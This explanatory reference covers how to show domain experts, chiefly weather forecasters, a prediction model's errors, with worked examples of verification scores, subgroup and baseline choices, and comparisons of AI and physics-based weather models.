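# Showing Experts a Prediction Model's Errors So That They Can Judge It Themselves

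## What an expert needs in order to judge a prediction model

A prediction model uses what is known about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as tomorrow's lowest temperature or a patient's chance of returning to hospital. The people who act on the estimate usually did not help build the model. They receive a short summary of its performance, often a single average, and must decide when to rely on the model and when to overrule it.

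A meteorologist is on night duty in northern Norway in January. Her office has just received a new model. According to the accompanying note, the average size of its temperature errors is 1.6 °C, compared with 1.9 °C for the model she has used for years. (All figures here are invented.) The sky is clearing over an inland valley, and the new model predicts a minimum of −14 °C, while the old one predicts −18 °C. She knows from experience that the old model runs about two degrees too warm on nights like this, so she would correct its prediction to −20 °C. She doesn't know how the new model errs on such nights. Its lower average error is a reason to prefer it in general, but it could do worst on clear January nights in valleys.

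*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with 50 duty forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. The forecasters considered the existing models, which calculate the weather from physical equations, mostly reliable on temperature, but said they predict temperatures that are too high on the coldest winter nights. In Bergen and Oslo, forecasters also discussed models that learn from past data and what they would require before trusting them as much as the traditional ones.

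### Predictions, outcomes and the people involved

The prediction is the value the model gives, −14 °C in the example. The outcome is what then happens. The error is the prediction minus the outcome, so a positive error means the prediction was too high. If the thermometer in the valley reads −20 °C at dawn, the error is +6 °C. For a model that assigns labels, such as fog or no fog, an error is a wrong label. Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with observations "verification".

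Outcomes are measurements, which have faults of their own. Remes and colleagues point out that gauges catch too little precipitation, especially snow, and that a weather station may not represent well the grid square for which the model computes its value. Part of what looks like model error can therefore come from the observation.

The developer is the person or team that builds, tests and presents the model. Developers usually calculate errors on a test set, a collection of past cases they kept out of training, and then summarise those errors in a single number called an aggregate metric (the next section gives the formulas). A forecast record is a more detailed archive that pairs each past prediction with its inputs, date, model version and outcome, and it keeps growing once the model is in use.

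An aggregate metric means little without a baseline, which is a simple rule, older model or current practice to compare the new model with. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts of which 83% are correct. Forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time, because 260 of the 365 days were dry. The guide uses the word "skill" for accuracy relative to such a baseline, since forecasts can be accurate simply because the weather is easy to forecast.

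The duty forecaster is a domain expert (some papers say "subject matter expert"), meaning someone who knows the field and uses the model's output but did not build the model. Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022), in *Are Metrics Enough?*, interviewed six such experts and seven data scientists at a large pharmaceutical company about models that predict a quantity. Both groups cared about a model's strengths, weaknesses and odd cases. But the experts reported feeling overwhelmed by presentations and discouraged from asking for clarification, and the researchers concluded that performance metrics alone were not enough for people who had to make decisions with the model. Thirteen people at one company is a small sample, but the Norwegian forecasters made a similar complaint. They cared less about summary statistics than about how models perform in particular situations, and they wanted better access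 to information they could use on a shift more than they wanted additional data.

Developers and experts need different things from the same errors. Developers look for systematic faults to repair and for the effect of their latest change to the model, while a forecaster wants to know how far to trust the current guidance. Verification has often favoured developers' needs. In a review of a verification textbook, Glahn (2004) objected that much of the discussion seemed to aim at improving a forecast system, when he had expected it to concentrate on judging how good a set of forecasts is.

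### Behaviour and explanation

Error information can describe what a model tends to get wrong, for example that it is on average five degrees too warm on clear January nights in inland valleys. It can also explain why the model produced a given output, for example that it gave −14 °C mainly because of the cloud cover at six o'clock.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, also distinguish describing a model's behaviour from explaining its predictions. They use the term "behaviour description" for details of how a system performs on a subgroup, meaning a set of cases that share a describable feature. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. LIME, a well-known explanation method, instead fits a simple model to the neighbourhood of a single case to show which inputs most influenced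 the prediction.

Both kinds of information are meant to improve the expert's mental model, her working idea of when the prediction model is right and when it is wrong. She uses this idea to decide whether to rely on the prediction model, that is, to act on its output. Reliance is appropriate when the output is more likely to be right than her own judgement.

This reference is mainly about a model's behaviour because anyone who has the predictions and the outcomes can check claims about it, without access to the model's internals. It is much harder to test an explanation of why the model produced an output against anything the expert can observe. Cabrera and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on an AI system whether it was right or wrong.

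Explanation is still useful because a forecast record cannot show how a model will handle a kind of storm that is new to it. The Norwegian forecasters asked for both kinds of information. They wanted the model verified against observations and existing models, but they also wanted to know what data it was trained on, what extreme events that data included, and whether its forecasts are physically consistent.

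### Consistency, quality and value

Even a complete description of a model's errors leaves open whether its forecasts are any use. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the issues in an essay that verification specialists still cite. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three types of goodness:

- Consistency is the correspondence between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. A forecaster who expects −20 °C but issues −17 °C to avoid alarming people has given an inconsistent forecast.
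- Quality is the correspondence between forecasts and observations. Error statistics measure this.
- Value is the economic or other benefit that decision makers obtain by using the forecast.

A forecast can be of high quality and still have no value to its user. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, discuss a farmer whose crops lie in the path of a hailstorm. When they wrote in the 1990s, warnings of severe thunderstorms generally came less than an hour ahead. A farmer could do very little to save a crop in that time, so even a perfectly accurate warning would not have reduced the loss. The farmer's real decision is whether to buy hail insurance, and for that he needs to know how often hail falls in the district.

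A forecast can also score poorly and still be useful. The JWGFVR guide describes a detailed model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong places. Most standard scores would rate this forecast as poor, but a forecaster preparing a public warning for the region might find it very valuable.

The value of a forecast also differs from one user to the next, which Doswell and Brooks explain with the cost/loss ratio. Suppose that a fruit grower can spray her trees against frost at a cost C, and that frost would cause a loss L if she didn't spray. If the probability of frost is p, and spraying prevents the whole loss, then spraying costs C while doing nothing costs pL on average. Spraying therefore pays when pL is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. A grower with a cost of 1,000 and a possible loss of 10,000 should spray at any probability above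 10%. A neighbour who faces the same loss but whose protection costs 5,000 should spray only above 50%, so if the forecast probability is between 10% and 50%, the first grower should spray and the neighbour should not.

A model can therefore improve on a developer's chosen metric and become worse for some of its users. For example, a developer can raise a common metric, the share of actual events that the model predicted, just by making the model predict the event more often. Users for whom each false alarm does serious harm are then worse off, because the model raises more false alarms. Murphy likewise noted that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that higher quality may not even bring more value unless one takes the many aspects of quality into account.

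Error information is also meant to narrow the gap between a forecast's quality and its value. According to *What is the true value of forecasts?*, traditional calculations of a forecast's value assume that users know and understand its performance perfectly. Real users do not, so the duty forecaster with two numbers in front of her may not benefit from an excellent model because she cannot tell on which nights it is excellent.

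### What makes scrutiny independent

A developer can supply a lot of error information and still determine in advance what the expert will conclude, by choosing the cases, comparisons and wording. Experts judge a model independently when they choose the questions and comparisons and draw their own conclusions. To do this, they need access to individual cases, free choice of subgroup and baseline, outcomes that the developer does not control, and freedom to reach an unfavourable verdict. These four conditions are this report's working criteria, not an established standard. Each addresses a problem that people run into when they verify forecasts.

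An expert needs access to individual cases because scores can misrepresent what happened. A high-resolution model that places a shower slightly to the side of its true position receives a double penalty, once for missing the rain where it fell and once for predicting rain where none fell. An expert who can look at the map will recognise a near miss. JWGFVR counts this visual comparison among the oldest and best verification methods, but warns that it is very prone to individual bias. Looking at cases can therefore supplement counting errors but cannot replace it.

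**Free choice of subgroup and baseline.** When developers pool all cases, the most common conditions dominate the result. Suppose the invented model's errors average 1.4 °C on 95 ordinary nights and 5.4 °C on five clear, very cold ones. The overall average is (95 × 1.4 + 5 × 5.4) / 100 = 1.6 °C, the figure in the developer's note. If the old model's errors average 1.9 °C on both sorts of night, the new model has smaller errors overall, but its errors are nearly three times as large as the old model's on the cold nights, when frost does the damage. Only someone who thinks to separate the cold nights will discover this, and the forecaster is more likely to think of it than the developer. Five nights is a very small sample, though, and a person who tries enough subgroups will eventually find a bad one by chance.

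The choice of baseline can likewise decide whether an expert judges a model to be good. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a paper in the archive of the US weather agency NOAA, lists the usual standards of comparison as climatology (the long-term average), persistence (the assumption that conditions will not change) and the forecasts of another level of the service. Beating the long-term average is an easy test for a modern model. The relevant baseline for a duty forecaster is the model she already uses. For the Norwegian forecasters, an important condition for trust was that a model perform at least as well as their existing systems.

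**An expert needs outcomes that the developer does not control.** Tveter (2022) remarks in *Verification Handbook* that the weather soon makes clear whether a forecast was useful. No developer can alter the temperature at dawn, although one who picks the stations that count in the test can still have some influence on the result. The need is harder to meet in other fields. If a hospital's recorded outcome is a diagnosis that a doctor entered after seeing the model's prediction, that outcome depends partly on the model.

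An expert needs **freedom to reach an unfavourable verdict**, which depends more on the institution than on any tool. Pagano, Casati and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Operational Weather Forecast Verification and Evaluation*, drew on online workshops and polls with operational staff from six countries and found that concern over reputational damage was one of the institutional difficulties. An agency worried about its reputation has a motive to keep poor results quiet. Milder pressures may matter too. The experts at the pharmaceutical company felt discouraged from asking even clarifying questions. In Norway, model developers and verification scientists led the workshops, and Remes and colleagues acknowledge that their framing may have influenced what the forecasters reported.

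### Adopting a model, relying on it and stopping it

Error information can serve three different decisions, and material that suits one of them may be nearly useless for another.

Adoption is the decision whether to use a model at all. An organisation makes it slowly, based on many cases. The Norwegian forecasters wanted a new model to run beside the existing ones for at least 6 to 12 months, so that they would see it in a wide range of weather, and they asked for case studies of rare and extreme events. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology has a verification system, Jive, which includes dashboards for comparing the performance of competing forecast systems (Loveday et al., 2024).

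The duty forecaster has minutes tonight to decide whether to rely on a single output. Even a model that was well worth adopting can be wrong about this valley. She needs to know how the model performed on similar nights and over the past few hours, and the Norwegian forecasters asked for tools of both kinds. Jive has daily dashboards that show forecasters how recent forecasts performed. This decision has received less attention elsewhere. The JWGFVR guide gives three main reasons to verify forecasts: to monitor their quality, to improve it and to compare forecast systems. Helping someone decide whether to rely on a particular forecast is not among them. At the Norwegian institute, too, verification developed largely for monitoring and reporting, although the forecasters saw it mainly as support for decisions during their shifts.

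Stopping or correcting a system already in use requires monitoring it over time, because a model that passed its tests can deteriorate or meet conditions that the tests did not include. It also requires authority, because a forecaster can disregard a bad output on her own but usually needs someone else's agreement to withdraw the model or have it repaired. This decision is part of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and have the knowledge, time and authority to disregard, correct or stop it. In some settings, they have a legal duty to do so.

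Correcting a model's faults often takes longer than an outsider would expect. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one fault and then saw the model begin failing in unrelated ways. The data needed for a fix can also be expensive or hard to find. Experts may therefore work for a long time with a model that has known faults. An update can then make their knowledge of the old version misleading, so the same researchers propose issuing new behaviour descriptions with the new model.

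## Turning past forecasts into error statistics

An analyst turns a forecast record into error statistics by summarising the errors in a few numbers. Each number leaves out some information about the errors, so to judge the model, an expert has to know what is missing.

The JWGFVR guide illustrates the common summaries with ten daily temperature forecasts, in °C:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
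|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Observed | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Error | +6 | +2 | −3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |

### Average errors

The mean error, or bias, is the sum of the errors divided by their number. Here it is 8/10 = +0.8 °C, so the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. Errors of opposite sign cancel, so a model that is 10 °C too warm on half the days and 10 °C too cold on the other half has a mean error of zero.

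The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The sizes of the ten errors add up to 28 °C, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. It doesn't show whether the forecasts tend to be too warm or too cold. It also doesn't distinguish a model that is 2.8 °C off every day from one that is exactly right on nine days and 28 °C off on the tenth.

For the root mean squared error (RMSE), the analyst squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root. The squares add up to 100, so the mean squared error (MSE) is 10 and the RMSE is √10, or about 3.2 °C. Squaring gives large errors more weight. The 6 °C error on day 1 makes up 21% of the total absolute error but 36% of the total squared error. The RMSE therefore suits a user who can tolerate many small errors but not a big one. Like the MAE, it does not show the direction of the errors, and according to the guide,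 it may encourage conservative forecasting.

The MSE also mixes two components that an expert would treat differently. Call the bias b and split each error e into b and a remainder, e − b. Then e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)². The remainders average zero, so the middle term vanishes when the analyst averages over all cases. This leaves

MSE = b² + variance of the errors,

where the variance is the average of (e − b)². In the example, 10 = 0.64 + 9.36.

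An expert who knows a model's bias can remove it. Suppose one model has a bias of 3 °C and an error variance of 1, and another has no bias and an error variance of 10. Both have an MSE of 10. Subtracting 3 °C from every output of the biased model cuts its RMSE from 3.2 to 1 °C, but no constant correction improves the other model. The duty forecaster in the opening example makes this kind of correction when she subtracts two degrees from the old model's prediction. She does this only on clear winter nights because bias can vary with the situation. A model's overall mean error may be zero even if its predictions are too warm on cold nights and too cold on mild ones.

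R², the coefficient of determination, sets the squared errors against the spread of the outcomes:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outcomes from their mean).

The ten observed temperatures average 14.2 °C and their squared deviations from that average add up to 507.6, so R² = 1 − 100/507.6 = 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model did no better than someone who always predicted the average outcome. R² doesn't show how many degrees the model is off, and it depends on how varied the test cases were. If the model had made the same errors in a spell of steady weather, with squared deviations adding up to only 125, R² would have been 0.20.

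Some authors use R² to mean the squared correlation coefficient, which is 0.84 here. Bias does not affect correlation. Adding 10 °C to every forecast would leave the squared correlation at 0.84 but lower R² as defined above to −1.48.

R² is a special case of the skill score, 1 − (model error / baseline error), with the MSE as the error and the average outcome as the baseline. Another baseline is persistence, which here predicts the previous day's temperature. On days 2 to 10, the absolute errors of persistence add up to 41 °C and those of the forecasts to 22 °C, so the skill is 1 − 22/41 = 0.46. With squared errors, the same nine days give 1 − 64/249 = 0.74. A skill score therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know both the baseline and the error measure.

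A skill score can also rise because the baseline got worse. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI weather models with a physics-based system on record-breaking weather over land in 2022. All five were ensembles, which produce many alternative forecasts for the same time to represent uncertainty. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew as temperatures went further beyond the old record, partly because the physics-based system predicted such extreme heat too often.

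### Ordinary days and stormy days

Like the average that hid the new model's large errors on cold nights, all these measures depend on the mix of cases in the record. Imagine a harbour authority that compares two models of wind speed over 100 days, of which 90 were ordinary and 10 stormy. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other examples below unless a source is named.)

| Mean absolute error, in knots | 90 ordinary days | 10 stormy days | All 100 days |
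|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Model B | 2 | 20 | 3.8 |

Model B's overall MAE is (90 × 2 + 10 × 20)/100 = 3.8 knots, so it is more accurate than model A on average. But in storms, when the authority has to decide whether to close the harbour, its errors are five times as large as model A's.

The result depends on how many storms fell in the test period. B has the lower average error only if fewer than one day in nine is stormy. With 12 storms in 100 days, B's average error would be 4.2 knots and A's would be lower, although neither model had changed. The result also depends on the metric. If every error were exactly as large as the average for its kind of day, the RMSE would be 4 knots for A and 6.6 for B. A developer would then recommend A based on the RMSE but B based on the MAE.

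The same thing happens with real forecasts. Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, describe an earlier study of temperature forecasts in which the ordinary MSE showed no statistically significant difference between meteorologists and automated guidance. But a version of the MSE weighted towards extreme temperatures showed that the meteorologists predicted the extremes better.

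Calculating errors separately for storms helps, but the results can mislead if the analyst picks out the storms by their outcomes. If the wind on certain days is equally likely to reach 20 or 40 knots, and nobody can tell in advance which, the best forecast of the average is 30 knots. When the analyst keeps only the days that turned out stormy, this forecast looks 10 knots too low every time. A model that always predicts 40 knots looks perfect, because the analyst has thrown away its false alarms. Verification specialists call this the "forecaster's dilemma" because forecasters who face such a test must choose between an honest forecast and an exaggerated one that scores better.

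This point bears on a dispute about AI weather models. Zhang and others (2026) found that three such models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. They concluded that the models have limited ability to extrapolate beyond past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would show errors that grow in this way. An analyst can avoid the distortion by selecting days according to what was known when the model made its forecast, or by using a score that includes every day but gives more weight to high values. In the harbour example, the column for ordinary days partly serves this purpose, because a model that predicted a storm every day would have very large errors there.

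### Hits, misses and false alarms

Some decisions turn only on whether an event will happen. The forecast record then reduces to four counts, which the JWGFVR guide gives for its made-up year of rain forecasts:

| | Rain observed | No rain observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 hits | 38 false alarms |
| No rain forecast | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives |

The hit rate is the share of rainy days that had a rain forecast, 82/105 = 78%. The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that fell on days that stayed dry, 38/120 = 32%. The similarly named false alarm *rate* is the share of dry days that had a rain forecast, 38/260 = 15%. A developer can accurately report only the smaller of the two false alarm figures, so the expert needs to ask for the denominator.

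The correct negatives made constant forecasts of "no rain" look accurate, and their influence grows as the event gets rarer. The threat score leaves them out and divides the hits by all days on which rain fell or was forecast, which gives 82/143 = 57% here. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although they rarely do the user equal harm.

### Small numbers of events

Rare events also provide little evidence. If a model missed 3 out of 10 storms, its observed miss rate is 30%, but models with quite different long-run miss rates could easily produce the same count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For an observed share p in n cases, the limits of the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, are

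[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 3 misses in 10 storms (p = 0.3, n = 10), the interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so ten storms are too few to tell whether a model misses one storm in nine or more than half. With 30 misses in 100 storms, the interval narrows to 22–40%. Even a model that missed none of ten storms could have a long-run miss rate as high as 28%.

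The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but weather cases often aren't. Ten stormy days in one month may come from only three or four weather systems, and fifty stations under the same storm are not fifty separate tests. Loveday and Hertneky therefore average over stations before comparing two models, and they use a statistical test that allows for similarity between successive times. They also score both models on the same stations and times, so neither benefits from easier weather.

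In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations have covered only one or a few years, a short period compared with atmospheric timescales. They recommend techniques such as bootstrapping, in which the analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the record to see how much the score varies.

A longer test period would help, but it can bring test cases closer to the data a model learned from. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall forecasts over Africa, mainly uses years after 2020, although developers had used data from 2016 to 2022 for the final tuning of operational versions. The researchers accepted this overlap to get a larger sample, but it may make the models look better than they would be on new weather. Loveday and Hertneky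 instead began their test in 2022, because developers had tuned the AI model they were testing on data through 2021.

### Intervals and probabilities

A model may give a range instead of a single value, for example a wind of 15 to 25 knots with 90% confidence. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges, and for well-calibrated 90% ranges it is about 90%. A model that gave a range of 0 to 100 knots every day would have high coverage but be useless, so an analyst should also report the width of the ranges.

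A model's intervals can have correct coverage overall but not in storms. Suppose its 90% intervals contain the outcome on 855 of 900 ordinary days and on 45 of 100 stormy days. Overall coverage is 900 in 1,000, which matches the stated 90%, but on the stormy days the wind falls outside the interval more often than inside it.

A single case shows very little about the accuracy of probability forecasts. Rain after a forecast of 30%, for example, is not an error. The analyst has to group forecasts with the same stated probability and count how often the event followed. The table shows these counts for 200 gale forecasts, half for the coast and half for inland areas.

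| Stated probability | Forecasts | Gales | Observed frequency | Coast | Inland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 19 of 20 (95%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. When calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, as it does for the 200 forecasts taken together. Points lie above the diagonal where the event happened more often than forecast, and below it where the event happened less often. Analysts often add the number of forecasts behind each point, which matters because a point based on 20 cases can lie well off the diagonal by chance.

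In separate diagrams for the two areas, all the coastal points would lie above the diagonal and all the inland points below it. The overall frequency at each stated probability is an average of the coastal and inland frequencies, so the two deviations cancel. A model calibrated in both areas must be calibrated overall, but the reverse doesn't follow. Relying on the overall diagram can be costly for a user. A coastal harbour whose cost/loss ratio is 50% would take no precautions on days with a stated probability of 40%, although gales followed on 60% of them.

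The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a gale counting as 1 and no gale as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the gale comes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The 200 forecasts average 0.149. Always forecasting 33%, the overall frequency of gales, would score 0.221, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.149/0.221 = 0.33.

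That constant forecast of 33% would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would never help anyone to decide on which day to act. The Brier score reflects both qualities, because it is the sum of three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures how far the observed frequencies lie from the stated probabilities, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies at different stated probabilities lie from the overall frequency, so it is zero for the constant forecast. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. For the gale forecasts, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0.072 + 0.221 = 0.149.

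Because of the uncertainty term, a low Brier score may only mean that the event is rare. Measured against a constant forecast of each area's own gale frequency, the model has more skill on the coast (0.33) than inland (0.21), even though its Brier score is better (lower) inland, at 0.131 compared with 0.167 on the coast.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe, a practice Murphy called consistency. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score from one event to a range of values by adding up the scores for every possible threshold, such as wind above 10 knots, above 11 knots and so on. For a single-valued forecast, it equals the absolute error. Analysts who care about extremes can count only the thresholds above a chosen level but keep the days without extremes, so that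 false alarms still worsen the model's score.

### Why no single score suffices

Each of these measures summarises part of the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which gives the relative frequency of each pair of forecast and observed values. *A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) made this distribution the basis of verification.

For a yes/no event, the joint distribution consists of the four cells in the rain table, expressed as shares of all days. The shares add up to 100%, so a full description takes three numbers, and a single score leaves information out. For example, a different set of forecasts for the same year, with 49 hits, 5 false alarms, 56 misses and 255 correct negatives, would also be correct on 83% of days but would predict only 47% of the rainy days instead of 78%. A full description of the gale table, with three stated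 probabilities and two outcomes, takes five numbers. For a model that states probabilities in steps of 10%, from 0 to 100%, it takes 21.

An analyst can read the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes in two ways. One is to start from the forecast and look at how often the model gave each value and what happened afterwards, using the reliability diagram and the false alarm ratio. The other is to start from the outcome and look at how often each one occurred and what the model had predicted beforehand, using the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A forecaster on duty knows the forecast but not the outcome, so the statistics that start from the forecast are more relevant to her. She can't work out from a hit rate of 78% alone how likely rain is when the model predicts it.

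*Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1992) later proposed a diagnostic approach based on the joint distribution in place of the traditional handful of overall measures. But even the complete distribution pools cases regardless of place, season and weather. An analyst could not find the difference between coast and inland in the joint distribution of all 200 gale forecasts, and would have to go back to the forecast record, which gives each case's location and date.

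### A correct feature in the wrong place

Comparing values place by place exposes forecasts of showers and other small features to the double penalty, which can make a useful forecast score worse than a useless one. For example, a shower might drop 10 mm of rain on one of ten neighbouring grid squares and leave the rest dry.

| Forecast | MAE, in mm | MSE, in mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the square next to the right one | 2 | 20 |
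| No rain anywhere | 1 | 10 |
| 5 mm in both squares | 1 | 5 |

The first forecast has the right amount of rain and is only one square off, but it gets the worst score. The blurred forecast has the lowest MSE, although it never shows the intensity that occurred. Point-by-point scores therefore tend to favour models that produce smooth maps.

Neighbourhood methods reduce the problem by comparing each observation with all the forecast values in the surrounding area. In Loveday and Hertneky's version, each value counts as an equally likely prediction for the station. With a neighbourhood of three squares, the forecast with the displaced shower gives a one-in-three chance of 10 mm where the rain fell, while the forecast without rain still gives no chance.

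They tested the method on six-hour rainfall at US weather stations, using 973 forecast runs from January 2022 to August 2024. They compared GraphCast, an AI model with grid squares about 25 km across, with HRRR, a physics-based model with 3 km squares. When they used only the grid value at each station, GraphCast scored better on heavy rain at every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). When they used a neighbourhood of roughly 21 by 27 km for both models, HRRR scored better at the shorter lead times but not at the longer ones. For rainfall of all amounts, HRRR scored better at every lead time in the comparisons over similar areas.

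The size of the neighbourhood thus helped to determine the winner, and no size is correct for every user. A large neighbourhood suits a forecaster preparing a warning for a region. Airport staff need to know whether the storm will hit the runway, so for them a displacement of 20 km is a real error.

### Observations that do not represent the forecast

A thermometer measures temperature at a single point, so its reading will often differ from even a perfect prediction of the average temperature in a grid square. If this difference is typically 2 °C (a variance of 4) and is unrelated to the model's errors, the measured MSE is the model's true MSE plus 4. A perfect model then appears to have an RMSE of 2 °C. Models with true RMSEs of 1 and 2 °C appear to have RMSEs of 2.2 and 2.8 °C, so the better model's errors look only about a fifth smaller when they are actually half as large.

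Random differences of this kind make it harder to tell which model is better, but a systematic fault in the observations can make the worse model look better. If a gauge catches only 70% of the snow, a model that correctly predicts 10 mm appears 3 mm too high, and a model that wrongly predicts 7 mm appears perfect.

Analysts often check global models against a reanalysis instead of station measurements. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. This is a problem for AI weather models because most of the global ones were trained on one reanalysis, ERA5. Loveday and Hertneky warn that faults in ERA5, such as too little rain over the United States, may carry over into the AI models and go unnoticed if forecasts are also checked against ERA5.

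Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated their comparison using another reference, the starting fields of a high-resolution model at ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. The AI ensembles' advantage for record heat largely persisted. But when they returned to older, single-valued forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking of models.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) also compares the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, which the AI models had not directly learned from. The AI model WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based system's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours ahead and by 19% at 84 hours. This supports the result from the ECMWF reference, though both gridded references already incorporate the station data. Between 50 and 52% of the station records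 still lay above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Even a good ensemble would have a high share of such misses, because these cases were selected by their extreme outcomes.

### When the score is also the training target

Developers of AI weather models use error scores to train the models as well as to test them. The score can therefore affect how a model behaves, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction*, a World Meteorological Organization report on a workshop of more than 200 experts in October 2025. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth and others to forecasts with too much rain.

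Training on squared error makes predictions smooth, as the wind example shows. When 20 and 40 knots are equally likely, a prediction of 30 always has a squared error of 100, while a prediction of 40 has a squared error of 0 or 400, which averages 200. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore predict 30 knots, a wind that never occurs on those days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) notes that comparing models by MSE arguably favours AI models trained this way, and that weighting the MSE towards extremes does not remove the advantage.

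Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same score, or whether testing it with a different one would be unfair to the model. They leave the question open. For the expert, the answer depends on the decision she has to make. If squared error represents her losses well, she wants a model that minimises it. But minimising squared error can produce a prediction halfway between a calm day and a storm, which is of little use to a forecaster who must warn of damaging gusts.

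Storm Ciarán struck the UK and Europe in November 2023. In a study that Bröcker and colleagues describe, AI models generally got the storm's track right but not the strength of its winds. A score based on the storm's position would have missed the error that mattered most to people on the coast.

Newer AI ensembles smooth much less because their developers train them to represent the range of possible outcomes instead of the average. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, they outperformed the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, but their advantage for wind faded at longer lead times and for more extreme records. The researchers also split each score into cases where the weather broke the record and cases where it did not, and some of the improvement came mainly from the cases without a record. An expert who wants advance warning of records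 would need to see that split, because the total score does not show whether a model predicts records better or only gives fewer false alarms.

Experts who look at forecast maps may disagree with objective scores. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern reports on a 2024 US testbed whose participants rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and the GFS, an established physics-based model. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, one of the AI models, best on 4. The GFS ranked best less often on the objective scores. McGovern thinks participants probably liked the GFS's more realistic detail. Their preference is hard to interpret because realistic detail a week ahead can easily be in the wrong place.

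Scores for single variables also do not test whether a forecast is physically coherent, such as whether its winds fit its pressure field. The Norwegian forecasters wanted this coherence, and Remes and colleagues connect their wish to recent work on explaining AI forecasts by Bröcker and colleagues and by Casati and others, in *Operational Verification of Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2026). Bröcker and colleagues explain why the problem is more serious for AI models. The designers of a physics-based model build in balances such as the conservation of mass, so a violation means the model has a mistake. An AI model can learn these balances only from data, and keeping to them in past cases gives less assurance that it will behave correctly in an unusual storm.

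In-depth assessment of AI weather models is "still very incomplete", according to the announcement of WMO's June 2026 *Ver-AI Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts*. One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Bröcker and colleagues observe that forecast providers have an incentive to overrate their forecasts, and can do so even with objective scores by choosing favourable variables, periods and measures. They want evaluators to include criteria on which AI models do badly. But it is usually skilled people looking at maps who find such faults, for instance rain over a desert where none should fall. The researchers see no straightforward way to turn that skill into a general set of metrics.

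## Presenting a model's overall performance

Experts often first see a model's error statistics in a presentation. A data scientist shows slides, gives a few scores and proposes that the organisation adopt the model, and the experts have to decide whether they agree. To explore what goes wrong at this point, Suh and colleagues interviewed the seven data scientists and six experts at the pharmaceutical company. The experts worked in drug safety, quality assurance, finance and the commercial side of the business. In interviews of about an hour, each participant said what they would need to know before recommending a new model, described a model they had dealt with at work, and explained how the other group could communicate better.

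### Seven communication problems

The researchers coded the transcripts by topic and identified seven problems. One is that **experts learn little from metrics and charts without an explanation**. The median data scientist brought up performance metrics 11 times in an interview, and the median expert 3.5 times. One expert said she was sceptical of scores and wanted to know where they came from and what the highest and lowest possible values were. The experts also found some of the data scientists' standard charts confusing.

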